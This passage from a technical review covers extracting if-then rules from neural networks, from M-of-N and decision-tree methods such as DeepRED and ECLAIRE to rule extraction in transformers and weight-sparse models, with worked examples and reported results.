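The intermediate terms do not help a reader here. H1 means "neither shape is round" if the jacket is not red and "the shapes are not both round" if it is, which is not a natural concept. Substitution removes these terms. The output rule stands for three pairs of hidden units, and each hidden rule stands for three conjunctions, so the result is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 conjunctions of inputs. Three of these do not involve the jacket. For instance, H1 and H2 are both on if the head and body are each neither round nor square, which means both are octagonal. The other 24 all require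 a red jacket and some condition on the shapes, and together they cover every figure with a red jacket. The 27 conjunctions therefore reduce to four: both round, both square, both octagonal, or jacket red.

If a rule contains a negated hidden unit, we need the conditions under which that unit is off. For an M-of-N rule these are easy to write down, because "M of N" fails exactly when at least N + 1 − M of the conditions are false. Another of Alexander and Mozer's test problems was to recognise "A and B, or else C and D with neither A nor B". Their network solved it with these rules:

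- H1 if 1 of {A, B, not C, not D}
- H2 if A and B
- output if H2 or not H1

H1 is off when all four of its conditions are false, which means A and B are off and C and D are on. Substituting this for "not H1" gives the original definition.

### The price of flattening

The second MONK's problem, "exactly two of the six attributes have their first value", goes the other way. Alexander and Mozer's network had two hidden units, and their rules express the concept as "at least 2 but not 3":

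- H1 if 2 of the six conditions hold
- H2 if 3 of the six conditions hold
- in the class if H1 and not H2

These three rules have 14 antecedents in total. To flatten them, we replace H1 with the 15 pairs of conditions that could be true, and "not H2" with the 15 sets of four conditions that could be false. Combining every pair with every set of four gives 225 conjunctions. In 210 of them, some condition would have to be both true and false. The remaining 15 have six antecedents each, or 90 in total, and are the conjunctions Towell and Shavlik gave for this problem. We can't shorten them, because changing any one of the six conditions changes the number of true conditions from two to one or three.

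When a rule joins two hidden units with "and", substituting N₁ rules for one unit and N₂ for the other produces N₁ × N₂ rules. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes this as "explosive growth" in two earlier methods that flatten rules layer by layer.

Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules would have grown in the same way. The shortened set that SUBSET produced has 36 rules: one for promoters, 12 for "minus 10", eight for "minus 35" and five for each of three intermediate conditions. Three of the "minus 35" rules each combine two of those conditions, so substituting the rules for the conditions turns these three into 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 rules. The other five use only inputs, bringing the total for "minus 35" to 80. Combining these with the 12 rules for "minus 10" gives 960 conjunctions, although some of them would be redundant or contradictory.

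The hierarchy is clearly better for promoters, because biologists already know what "minus 10" and "minus 35" mean. Hidden units in ordinary networks have no such names. Towell and Shavlik mention a 1990 method by Sestito and Dillon that can supply some. It adds the network's outputs to its inputs, trains the network, and looks for ordinary inputs whose weights resemble those of an added input. This can reveal a hierarchy such as "a robin is a bird, and a bird is an animal", but only if the network has separate outputs for robins, birds and animals, so someone has to know the intermediate terms beforehand.

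### How errors combine

So far, every unit's rule has been exactly right, but an error in one rule doesn't always make the final answer wrong. In the first MONK's problem, suppose an extraction method drops the jacket condition from H1's rule, leaving "H1 if head not round and body not round". The shortened rule disagrees with the unit on 48 of the 432 figures, those with a red jacket and exactly one round shape. But H2 and H3 are both on for these figures, and the output needs only two hidden units, so the final answer is still correct for every figure.

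Shortening the other hidden rules in the same way has a different result:

| Rules without the jacket | Figures on which each shortened rule is wrong | Figures on which the final answer is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H1 | 48 | 0 |
| H1 and H2 | 48 | 24 |
| H1, H2 and H3 | 48 | 72 |

Once all three rules are shortened, together they amount to "head and body have the same shape" and omit the jacket. Each hidden unit's rule is right for 89% of the figures, but the combined rules are right for only 83%.

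An output rule that needs all its conditions offers less protection against errors in the hidden units' rules. In the second problem, if the rule for H2 required four true conditions instead of three, both it and the final answer would be wrong for the 113 figures with exactly three. But if the rule for H1 wrongly left H1 off for the 12 figures with five or six true conditions, the final answer would not change, because H2 already keeps the output off for those figures.

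Errors in the hidden rules can also cancel out. If one rule is wrongly true and another is wrongly false for the same case, a 2-of-3 output rule still has the right number of true conditions.

When units are on-off, the joined rules can disagree with the network on a case only if at least one unit's rule is wrong for that case. The sum of the separate rules' error rates is therefore an upper limit on the error rate of the joined rules. For 30 hidden rules and one output rule, each wrong in 1% of cases, the actual rate could be anywhere from zero to 31%. Finding it requires comparing the joined rules with the network. It can also help to retrain later units after extracting the rules for earlier ones, as Alexander and Mozer did for breast tumours, because the later units can then compensate for some of the errors.

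A missing rule for a hidden unit can become a false rule for the network. If a search of the hand-built XOR network stopped before finding H's only rule, H would appear to be always off, and the combined rules would wrongly predict that the output is on when both inputs are on. Disconfirming rules prevent this error by establishing that H is off before we use "not H". Garcez and colleagues also combined the rules from separate parts of a network in a way that preserves soundness.

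### Analysing the network as a whole

Thrun thought that joining approximate rules was poorly suited to larger networks, because the errors could accumulate over many layers. He also argued against solving this by building only networks whose units are easy to read, because that would exclude most existing networks and discourage the distributed, in-between activations that many researchers credit for networks' success on new cases.

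The previous section used his alternative, validity interval analysis, to prove a rule by contradiction. The method applies to any rule of the form "if the inputs lie in these ranges, the answer is C", and it looks for the contradiction by repeating two steps:

1. In the forward step, it uses the ranges of one layer's activations to find the lowest and highest sums that each unit in the next layer can have, and narrows that unit's range accordingly.
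2. In the backward step, it turns each unit's range of activations into a range of sums, which limits what the units below can do. It narrows their ranges to match.

Both steps use linear programming, which finds the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum under linear constraints. If the ranges become impossible to satisfy, no input can break the rule, so the rule is proved.

A small network shows why the repetition matters. Its only input, x, ranges from 0 to 1. The input enters hidden unit H1 with a weight of 10 and a bias of −5, and H2 with a weight of −10 and a bias of 5. The output unit, O, has a weight of 10 on each hidden unit and a bias of −12. The units are logistic, so the activations of H1 and H2 always add up to 1. O's sum is therefore always −2, and O never fires. We would miss this if we looked only at each hidden unit's highest possible activation, because each can come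 close to 1, and O would fire if both did so at once.

To prove that O never fires, we assume that it does. The activations of H1 and H2 must then add up to more than 1.2:

| Round | Each hidden activation must exceed | So x must lie between | And neither hidden activation can exceed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 and 0.64 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.46 and 0.54 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | impossible | |

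In the first round, neither activation can exceed 1, so each must exceed 0.2. This limits x, which lowers the highest activation that either unit can reach. By the third round, each activation must exceed 0.6 but cannot, which is a contradiction. Unlike a test on sample inputs, the proof covers every value of x, including those between 0 and 1.

Validity interval analysis checks conjectures but doesn't generate them. Thrun mostly started from a single example, whose exact input values form a very narrow rule, and gradually widened the ranges for as long as the method could still prove the rule. He also described starting from "everything is in C" and splitting each conjecture that the method can't prove into narrower ones. Conjectures can also come from another learning program, such as one that grows decision trees. We could use joined rules from single units as conjectures too, and keep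 only those that the method can prove.

Thrun's main test was a robot arm with five joints, mounted on a table. A position of the joints is safe if it doesn't push the arm's tip into the table. Thrun trained a network on 8,192 examples to predict where the tip would be, then extracted rules for safe and unsafe positions. One rule started from a position with five joint angles and ended up with conditions on only two. Under this rule, a position is safe if the second angle is at most 90.5° and the third is at most 27.3°. The rule covers 17.1% of all possible positions.

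Most rules were far narrower. The first 10 covered 30.2% of the possible positions, the first 100 covered 47.8%, the first 1,000 covered 61.6% and the first 10,000 covered 84.4%. Thrun also writes that 11 rules covered more than half of the positions, which doesn't fit these figures. The boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, but each rule covers a box with straight sides, so no finite number of rules can cover everything, even with a perfect method of checking them.

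Thrun acknowledged that his method is slower than reading units individually. A method that considered all the layers at once, instead of one at a time, might prove more rules, but he warned that efficient methods of this kind might also accept wrong ones. He wrote that neural networks "are their own best description" and doubted that every network has an accurate and compact set of rules.

### Why checking a joined rule is hard

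The difficulty is not specific to Thrun's method. Wurm proved that deciding whether a given rule holds for a network is coNP-complete for two kinds of network. In the first, a ReLU network, each unit outputs its sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. In the second, which he calls a Boolean network, the inputs are 0 or 1, each unit is either fully on or fully off, and every weight and bias is −1, 0 or 1.

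A yes-no question belongs to the class coNP if every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. If a rule doesn't hold for a Boolean network, the proof is an input that violates the rule, which we can check by running the network on that input. A "yes" may have no short proof, because it means that the rule holds for every possible input. The coNP-complete questions are the hardest in the class. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

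3SAT, a standard example of a hard problem, shows where the difficulty comes from. A 3SAT puzzle has many clauses, each listing three conditions, such as "A is on, B is off or C is on". The problem is to decide whether any setting of the inputs makes at least one condition true in every clause. We can build a network with one hidden unit for each clause and an output unit that fires only if all the hidden units do. The rule "the output never fires" then holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Wurm's proof for ReLU networks follows this pattern.

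Each unit in this network is easy to read. Each hidden unit computes "1 of 3" and the output unit computes an AND, so decompositional extraction would produce a short and perfectly accurate hierarchy of rules. It would still be hard to find out whether the output unit can ever fire, because the hidden units share inputs, and a setting that satisfies one clause may violate another. One worst-case sum is enough to check a rule for a single unit, but this doesn't extend to a network because the worst cases for different units may not be able to occur together.

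Wurm's result covers M-of-N rules, which he defines to include "at least M", "exactly M" and "at most M" conditions. Checking them is at least as hard as checking ordinary rules, which are a special case. Both problems are in the same complexity class, because a counterexample to M-of-N rules can still be checked quickly.

He also asked when a set of rules determines everything a network does. For ReLU networks, a finite set of rules of these types can do this only if the network gives the same output for every input. Otherwise, a slightly different network could obey all the same rules, because they limit the output within a region but don't fix its slope. This matters for networks with continuous inputs and outputs, like Thrun's robot arm. With 0/1 inputs and yes-no answers, a finite set of rules can always determine the network, since we could list every input, although the list might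 be enormous.

### Joining circuits instead of rules

CoNP-completeness concerns the worst case, and some networks are much easier. Shi and colleagues analysed a whole network exactly by combining decision diagrams instead of written rules. A diagram can avoid much of the repetition that flattening causes. For "exactly two of six conditions", a diagram needs only 14 nodes because it just tracks how many conditions have been true so far, while the flattened rule needs 15 conjunctions with 90 antecedents in total.

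Shi and colleagues' network told handwritten 0s from 1s in images of 16 × 16 black or white pixels. Each unit in its first layer read a 3 × 3 patch of pixels, each unit in the second layer read a 2 × 2 patch of the first layer's outputs, and a single output unit combined the second layer's nine outputs. They trained the network with sigmoid units and then replaced these with units that are either on or off. Their results are therefore exact for the on-off network, but not for the sigmoid network.

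They compiled each unit into an exact circuit and connected the circuits in the same way as the units. The resulting hierarchy, like the network in the puzzle example, can be hard to answer questions about. They therefore worked upwards from the inputs and merged the circuits into a sentential decision diagram, a more compact relative of the decision diagrams described earlier. Merging two of these diagrams takes time proportional to the product of their sizes. A long series of merges can still produce a diagram of exponential size, but the diagram for this network, which was 98.74% accurate, had only 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges.

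Nobody could read a diagram of that size, but a computer can use it to answer questions about the network quickly. Shi and colleagues asked several:

- **Which pixels are enough to settle the answer?** For one image of a 0, three white pixels were enough. As long as they stay white, the network answers "0" whatever the other 253 pixels are.
- **Can the network be fooled?** Shi and colleagues kept those three pixels and filled in the rest to look like a 1. The network still answered "0".
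- **Which way does each pixel push the answer?** Most pixels can push it in only one direction. Some have no effect at all, including a block near the middle of the image that feeds a unit the output doesn't depend on.
- **How many pixels must change before the answer does?** They compared two networks that tell 1s from 2s, with accuracies of 98.18% and 96.93%. Averaged over all possible images, it takes at least 11.77 changed pixels to reverse the more accurate network's answer, but only 3.62 for the other.

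Nearly all of the 2²⁵⁶ possible images look like noise, so we can learn little about handwriting from the last comparison alone. On the test images, the averages were 4.47 and 2.61 pixels, so the more accurate network was still more robust, but by a much smaller margin.

The three-pixel explanation is a minimal sufficient subset for the whole network, like those the subset search finds for a single unit. It is short and exact, and it shows that the network can classify an image as a 0 even if the image contains nothing a person would recognise as a 0.

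## Can the approach work on deep networks?

El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that most of the methods they reviewed were designed for networks with at most three hidden layers. Many networks today are far deeper and wider, and their units are rarely just on or off.

In a wide network, a unit with 1,024 weighted inputs has about 10³⁰⁸ sets of conditions, so a blind search is infeasible. Template matching would still need only 262,656 candidate rules, which a computer can compare quickly. Short rules leave out small weights, which is a harder problem because a unit with this many inputs can have hundreds of them.

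Most deep networks use ReLU units, whose output has no upper limit. "Off" is clear for such a unit, but "on" could mean an activation of 0.1 or 50, and the next layer responds very differently to the two. Each extra hidden layer also adds unnamed intermediate terms to the rules. Replacing these terms with conditions on the network's inputs multiplies the number of rules, while keeping them lets errors in one layer's rules carry into the next.

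### What exactness costs

Lal and Mithal showed that rules can be extracted exactly from networks with ReLU units. Their method, NN2Rules, doesn't have to round each unit's output to on or off, because it records a list of conditions and a formula for the output under each one. In their tomato network, the first hidden unit outputs "medium + big" if the tomato is red and 0 otherwise, and the second has the same output for red tomatoes. The output unit adds the two and subtracts 1, so for red tomatoes its sum is 2 × (medium + big) − 1, which is positive if the tomato is medium or big.

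The price is the number of rules. Lal and Mithal trained networks with two hidden layers, of six and three units, on four data sets:

| Data set | Possible cases | Distinct positive cases in training data | Rules in exact list | Rules that match any training case | Fidelity of the shorter list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult (income) | 108,864 | 1,793 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 344 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% |
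| Nursery | 12,960 | 6,663 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 414 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% |

On the Adult dataset, the exact rule list is seven times longer than a list of every positive training case. Some of this length arises because NN2Rules processes the features in a fixed order, which splits rules into narrower ones. But these networks have only nine hidden units, and all their inputs are categorical.

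### Decision trees in place of weights

The main adaptation to deep networks runs examples through the network, records every unit's activation, and trains decision trees on those activations instead of searching the weights. The rules still refer to individual units, but they come from the units' behavior on those examples.

CRED, which Sato and Tsukimoto published in 2001, did this for networks with one hidden layer. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) illustrates it with a small example. First, the C4.5 program grows a decision tree that predicts the network's output from the hidden activations, which might give the rule "if h2 > 0.5 and h1 ≤ 0.6, then class 1". For each condition, CRED then grows a second tree that predicts from the inputs whether the condition holds. In the example, h2 exceeds 0.5 whenever the input i0 does. When i0 doesn't, h2 exceeds 0.5 only if another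 input, i1, is a or b rather than c. This gives three rules, one for each path through the second tree that ends with the condition being true.

After doing the same for "h1 ≤ 0.6", CRED substitutes these rules into the first one.

Trees solve a problem that on-off rules cannot. In an earlier example, no single cut-off for the hidden unit H was right for both output units. Each output unit's tree can use its own cut-off, so H can appear in the rules as two different conditions.

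We lose the guarantee that comes from checking the worst case, because a rule from a tree is only known to hold for the recorded examples, or for most of them.

DeepRED extends CRED to any number of hidden layers. For each class, it starts at the last hidden layer and works down, growing a decision tree to express each condition in terms of the layer below and skipping conditions it has already handled. It then merges the rules from the top down. After each merge, it deletes redundant conditions and impossible rules, such as one that requires an input to be both below 0.1 and above 0.2. An optional first step removes inputs the network doesn't need.

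Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on five networks against a black-box baseline, C4.5 trained directly on the network's answers. DeepRED did better on several tasks, including deciding whether an odd number of eight inputs are on, with 150 of the 256 possible cases as training examples. This task is especially hard for trees because no single input helps predict the answer, so a tree grown from the inputs has no good first split. Zilke and colleagues built the network by hand with layers of 8, 4, 4, 2 and 2 hidden units, sizes that suit a network which compares the inputs in pairs, then pairs of pairs. Each step is then a small problem that a tree can learn. The rules are still long once they are written in terms of the inputs, because this function needs 128 conjunctions of eight conditions each.

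The largest network in the DeepRED experiments had 784 inputs, the pixels of a handwritten digit, but only ten units in its first hidden layer. *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) describes DeepRED as requiring too much computation for images and other tasks with many inputs. It proposes growing a small tree for each hidden layer and using heatmaps instead of rules to relate the tree to the image.

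### ECLAIRE

DeepRED's cost comes mainly from replacing conditions one at a time, which multiplies rules in the way described earlier. If a rule has three conditions and the tree for each gives five rules, flattening produces 125 rules. ECLAIRE, the algorithm in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoids this by replacing the whole if-part at once:

1. Run the training examples through the network, and record its answers and the activations in every hidden layer.
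2. For each hidden layer separately, grow a tree that predicts the network's answer from that layer's activations, and turn it into rules.
3. For each of these rules, mark every example according to whether the entire if-part holds, and grow a new tree that predicts the marks from the original inputs.
4. Keep the new tree's rules for when the if-part holds, and give them the conclusion of the rule they replace.
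5. Pool the rules from all layers, and let the rules that apply to a case vote on the answer.

If the new tree also gives five rules, the three-condition rule becomes five rules instead of 125. ECLAIRE also rewrites each layer's rules directly in terms of the inputs, so further layers add rules but don't multiply them. With C5.0, the successor to C4.5, ECLAIRE's running time grows at most in proportion to d × N³ × m, for d hidden layers, N examples and at most m units in a layer, while DeepRED's worst-case time is exponential.

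The experiments compared ECLAIRE with DeepRED, with an optimised version of it called REM-D, and with a black-box method that trains C5.0 on the network's answers. There were six tasks:

- **XOR:** 1,000 artificial points with ten features, of which only the first two matter
- **MB-ER and MB-HIST:** two classifications of breast cancers from gene activity
- **MAGIC and MiniBooNE:** particle physics tasks with 19,020 and 130,065 examples
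- **Letters:** recognising the 26 letters of the alphabet

The networks had two to five hidden layers, with up to 128 units in each. The figures are averages over five splits of the data, using the best setting found for each method:

| Task | ECLAIRE, accuracy | ECLAIRE, fidelity | REM-D, fidelity | DeepRED, fidelity | Black-box, fidelity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XOR | 91.8% | 91.4% | 88.2% | 88.1% | 53.0% |
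| MB-ER | 94.1% | 94.7% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 93.0% |
| MB-HIST | 88.9% | 89.4% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| MAGIC | 84.6% | 87.4% | 81.1% | 81.0% | 85.4% |
| MiniBooNE | 91.4% | 94.6% | 87.3% | 86.4% | 94.1% |
| Letters | 55.7% | 55.7% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 60.3% |

The number of rules and the running time on a 2016 laptop were:

| Task | ECLAIRE | REM-D | DeepRED | Black-box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
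| XOR | 87 rules, 4 s | 3,337 rules, 116 s | 9,150 rules, 391 s | 1 rule, 0.2 s |
| MB-ER | 48 rules, 61 s | 1,573 rules, 155 s | 4,141 rules, 329 s | 22 rules, 21 s |
| MB-HIST | 30 rules, 54 s | 71 rules, 129 s | 599 rules, 523 s | 13 rules, 17 s |
| MAGIC | 396 rules, 58 s | 3,617 rules, 356 s | 5,143 rules, 708 s | 58 rules, 3 s |
| MiniBooNE | 1,485 rules, 2,931 s | 1,183 rules, 2,981 s | 263 rules, 3,983 s | 151 rules, 87 s |
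| Letters | 1,219 rules, 473 s | 13,144 rules, 1,577 s | 16,203 rules, 2,849 s | 468 rules, 5 s |

ECLAIRE is clearly better than the two older methods, REM-D and DeepRED. It produced far fewer rules on every task except MiniBooNE, where the older methods had to prune their trees severely to finish within six hours. It also usually needed less memory. On Letters, it used 2.8 GB, compared with 38 GB for REM-D and 46 GB for DeepRED. On MB-ER, it used 9.5 GB, more than REM-D's 7.3 GB, because it processes several parts of the task at once.

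ECLAIRE's rule count is also more predictable. On XOR, its standard deviation was 16, while REM-D's was 6,281, nearly twice REM-D's average rule count. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* attributes REM-D's variation to its trees, since a tree can change a lot when its training data change a little, and replacing conditions one at a time multiplies these differences. An earlier explanation was that some networks happen to learn more readable hidden layers than others.

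The comparison with the black-box method is much closer. On the tasks other than XOR, ECLAIRE's fidelity was 0.1 to 2 points higher on four and 4.6 points lower on Letters, and it needed two to ten times as many rules. On MB-HIST, 91.3% of the cases belong to one class, so always predicting that class would be more accurate than any of the methods.

XOR is the one task where looking inside the network made a large difference. As with the eight-input puzzle, neither important feature predicts the answer alone, so the black-box tree always gave the same answer. The hidden layers had already combined the two features, so ECLAIRE's trees could split on the combined values. Even so, ECLAIRE returned 87 rules for a function that needs four.

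On the Letters dataset, the network was 95% accurate, but the extracted rules agreed with it on little more than half of the cases. With 26 classes, only a few examples satisfy each hidden-layer rule, and decision trees learn poorly from such unbalanced data. Adding the original inputs as one more "layer" raised this agreement, called fidelity, to 64.7%, slightly above that of the black-box method.

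ECLAIRE's final rules contain only inputs, and several may vote on one case, so they don't describe what any hidden unit does. ECLAIRE uses the hidden units to find better input rules, but the original aim was to read the units themselves.

### M-of-N rules layer by layer

Odense and d'Avila Garcez stayed closer to that aim by looking for an M-of-N rule for each unit in terms of the layer directly below. Their method sorts the unit's inputs by weight and tries every M and N. They asked how good such rules can be in each layer.

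To apply it to units with graded activations, they had to choose a cut-off for each unit. For the unit being explained, they chose the cut-off that gave the most information about the network's final answer. For each of that unit's inputs, they chose the cut-off that gave the most information about whether the unit was above its own cut-off. An input can therefore have different cut-offs in the rules for different units, as in CRED.

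Each candidate rule R then received a score, and the lowest score won:

L(R) = E(R) + β × C(R)

E is the share of test cases in which the rule and the unit disagree. C is the rule's complexity, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1 based on the number of antecedents the rule would have if written as conjunctions. A larger β favours simpler rules. Repeating the search with different values of β shows how much accuracy each layer's rules lose as they become simpler.

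Odense and d'Avila Garcez tested three convolutional networks on handwritten digits. Each network had two convolutional layers, then an ordinary layer of 128 units, then an output layer. In a convolutional layer, many units share the same weights and each takes its input from a different patch of the image, so one rule is enough for each group of units that share weights. They gave every rule the network's real activations as inputs, so errors in one layer's rules could not affect the next layer's.

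The output layer gave by far the best rules:

| Data set | Accuracy, no penalty | Complexity, no penalty | Accuracy, β = 0.1 | Complexity, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces (Olivetti) | 100% | 0.03 | 99.9% | 0.024 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.6% | 0.7 | 98.7% | 0.06 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 99.3% | 0.28 | 98.8% | 0.06 |

(Accuracy here means agreement with the unit.)

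The rules became much simpler than the complexity scores suggest, because the scale is logarithmic. For a unit with 128 inputs, a complexity of 0.7 corresponds to about 10²⁷ antecedents, and 0.06 to about 220, roughly the size of a 3-of-9 rule. This reduction lowered agreement by less than one percentage point. However, agreement is high partly because of the task. An output unit for one digit should be on for only about a tenth of the images, so a rule that never fires would agree with it about 90% of the time.

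The hidden layers were much harder to describe with rules. In the second layer, rules of moderate complexity were wrong about 6% of the time. In the two networks trained in the ordinary way, rules for the third layer were the least accurate, and no level of complexity made their error acceptable. Odense and d'Avila Garcez think that many of the third layer's inputs are too weak individually to be included in a rule but together affect the result.

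Training mattered as well. Rules for a network with tanh units, which level off at −1 and +1, could be much simpler than those for a ReLU network without losing much accuracy. A third network learned its first three layers as an autoencoder, by compressing and reconstructing images. Its hidden layers were generally easier to describe, but no rule of any complexity described its output layer well. (The paper's abstract nevertheless lists autoencoders among the successes.)

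A better search might find better rules, since sorting by weight can miss the best rule when inputs are correlated. Tests on small networks suggest that the search method isn't the main problem. CORELS, a program that finds optimal rule lists, reached 93.4% agreement in the first layer of a network that rates cars, compared with 90.3% for M-of-N rules of similar complexity. It ran out of memory on a network for the promoter task with only 25 hidden units.

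Odense and d'Avila Garcez also tested the network and its extracted rules on 1,000 digit images altered slightly to fool the network. The network got every image wrong, but the most complex rules for its output layer got 376 right. The researchers see this as a possible defence against such attacks. But it also means that the rules failed to describe the network's behaviour on at least 37.6% of these images, although they matched it almost perfectly on ordinary ones.

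### Rules that stay inside the network

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that records which units in a chosen layer are on (above zero) or off, and grows a tree that predicts the network's answer, or whether that answer will be correct. Each path through the tree that ends in a single answer becomes a rule, such as "if unit 2 is on and unit 0 is off, the answer is 1". The tool doesn't translate these hidden units into inputs. A newer version also allows conditions on the exact activations.

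In a digit classifier, one rule for the digit 2 has 15 on-off conditions on a layer of 32 units. On test images, the rule was right 94.7% of the time when it applied, but it covered only 18.4% of the 2s that the network recognised correctly. So a full description would need many such rules.

Prophecy can also try to prove a rule with Marabou, a program that searches for counterexamples. The search covers only the range of inputs and activations spanned by the training examples that satisfy the rule. If the proof fails, Prophecy narrows the range and tries again, if necessary until only a single example is left and the proof is bound to succeed. A rule can therefore count as proved whether the proof covers a large region or just one example.

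Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, without any narrowing. This rule uses a layer with ten units, one for each digit, and mainly requires a high score for 5 and limited scores for the others. It means little more than that the network answers 5 when 5 scores highest. For the 15-condition rule, which uses a real hidden layer, Marabou ruled out six of the nine wrong answers and ran out of time on the other three.

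Gopinath and colleagues then tried a much larger network, CLIP, which matches images to captions. They recorded 263,168 activations from one layer for each of 497 pictures of cars and trucks, and looked for rules that predict whether CLIP classifies a picture correctly. The best rule for predicting a correct classification uses six activations. It made no mistakes on the training pictures but was right for only 67.0% of the test pictures it covered.

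They write that these rules show potential, but the reported rates imply a test set of 100 correctly classified pictures and 49 misclassified ones. Choosing pictures at random would therefore be right 67.1% of the time, so the rule appears to have learned nothing useful. With hundreds of thousands of activations and only about 350 training pictures, a tree can easily fit the training pictures perfectly by chance.

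*Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a new network whose units suit rule extraction. Each unit learns the shape of its own activation function, a Bernstein polynomial, which is a smooth curve controlled by a few adjustable numbers. The method divides the curve at its peaks, valleys and inflection points, and at regular intervals. Suppose a unit's sum ranges from −4 to 4, and its curve rises until the sum reaches 0 and then falls. The peak splits the range into "sum below 0" and "sum above 0", which can serve as conditions in rules. These conditions come from the learned curve, whereas a decision tree would have to find them from examples.

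The method uses only the first hidden layer, where each sum depends directly on the inputs. It tests combinations of conditions on the training data and keeps a small set of rules that cover many cases with few errors. A small decision tree handles any case that no rule covers.

On MAGIC, Bern2Edge produced 44 rules averaging 1.9 conditions each, compared with ECLAIRE's 396 rules averaging 3.8. Accuracy was almost the same, at 84.4% and 84.6% respectively. But each of ECLAIRE's conditions compares one input with a cut-off, while a condition in Bern2Edge limits a weighted sum of up to three inputs. These weighted conditions are like the weighted rules that MofN sometimes left behind, so the difference in readability is smaller than the counts suggest.

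Gamal El-Din and colleagues also report higher fidelity on MAGIC, 91.8% against 89.4% for ECLAIRE. But ECLAIRE's published result for MAGIC is 87.4%, and 89.4% is its result for MB-HIST. The two methods' scores measure agreement with different networks. The Bernstein network is a smaller replacement trained to imitate the original, so its rules explain the replacement rather than the original.

### Transformers

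Transformers, the networks behind language models, add a further difficulty. Their attention heads control how much each word draws on the words before it, so the effective connections change from one text to the next.

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues found a way to read rules from these heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model. They replaced units with features, which are directions in the space of activations. A separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns these features. Only a few are active at a time, and many are easier to interpret than single units. Using features responds to the objection that networks spread concepts over many units.

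For each output feature, they calculated two kinds of score from the head's weights:

- The **value score** of an earlier word's feature measures how strongly it promotes the output feature when the head attends to it.
- The **attention score** of a pair of features measures how strongly the current word's feature draws attention to the earlier word's feature.

If both scores are positive, the pair gives a rule. For example, one output feature in the first layer has the rule "if an earlier word is 'If' and the current word is 'then', the feature is active". Several such rules for one feature are joined by OR, like the conjunctions for an ordinary unit.

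Some pairs attract attention but have a negative value score, which gives "absence rules". In Friedman and colleagues' illustration, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" promotes "English", but "Montreal" followed by "speaks" suppresses it. A word like "Montreal" has the same role as a blocking set in SUBSET. Even in the first layer, more than a quarter of the features had absence rules. People who only look at texts that activate a feature tend to miss these rules, because the feature does not activate on the texts that would reveal them.

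About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well. The tests were fairly easy, though, because they compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with texts that didn't activate it at all, and left out weak activations. Later layers needed more rules and gave worse results. Their rules are also harder to read because the conditions refer to other learned features instead of words. Each list of 100 rules describes only one feature of one head, so the method is still far from producing a readable description of the whole model.

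Another approach is to train transformers with few connections to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. For a set of simple tasks, the smallest part of the model that could do the task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of similar quality. Removing that part severely damaged performance, so the model depended on it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones have an understandable role, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

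Neither paper extracts if-then rules, but sparse weights would remove one of the main obstacles. If only ten of a unit's thousands of weights are nonzero, a blind search has 1,024 sets to check. Graded activations would remain a problem. Thrun's objection to methods that need special training would also still apply, because the models people use today are not sparse. The 2025 paper partly addresses that objection by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with connections that translate between the two. González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz, in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction* (2017), had already tried retraining a deep network to make its rules easier to extract.

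### Is it worth looking inside?

El Mekkaoui and colleagues conclude that black-box methods suit deep networks best. They start from four properties that Thrun considered desirable: a method should work with any architecture and any training procedure, and its rules should be correct and compact. They also doubt that the behaviour of single units helps us understand a deep network, since each concept may involve many units.

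Black-box methods have the first two properties by design, but not the third, because a tree trained on a network's answers is an approximation, as El Mekkaoui and colleagues acknowledge. Their conclusion therefore depends on giving applicability to every network priority over correct rules. That priority is reasonable for large networks, where no method gives rules that are both exact and short.

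*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* argues that hidden layers are useful for rule extraction because each one gives another description of the same examples, which a black-box method ignores. Combining trees from several layers should also reduce the effect of quirks in any one tree, much as a random forest improves on a single tree. The results support this argument strongly on XOR, but only weakly on the other five tasks.

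Lal and Mithal give another argument for looking inside the network, based on its mistakes. A network often errs on cases unlike its training examples, and a tree grown from those examples has little information about such cases. They compared NN2Rules with a simple version of TREPAN, the black-box method described earlier, on the test cases that each network got wrong. The exact rules from NN2Rules always give the network's answer. On Cars, TREPAN's tree gave that answer for only 38.5% of the cases the network got wrong, although it agreed with the network on 95.1% of all test cases.

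Shortening the list reduces this advantage. With only the rules that match at least one training case, agreement on the network's errors was 98.2% for Adult, compared with 85.5% for TREPAN. On Cars it was 53.8%, and on Nursery it fell to 53.1%, below TREPAN's 87.5%.
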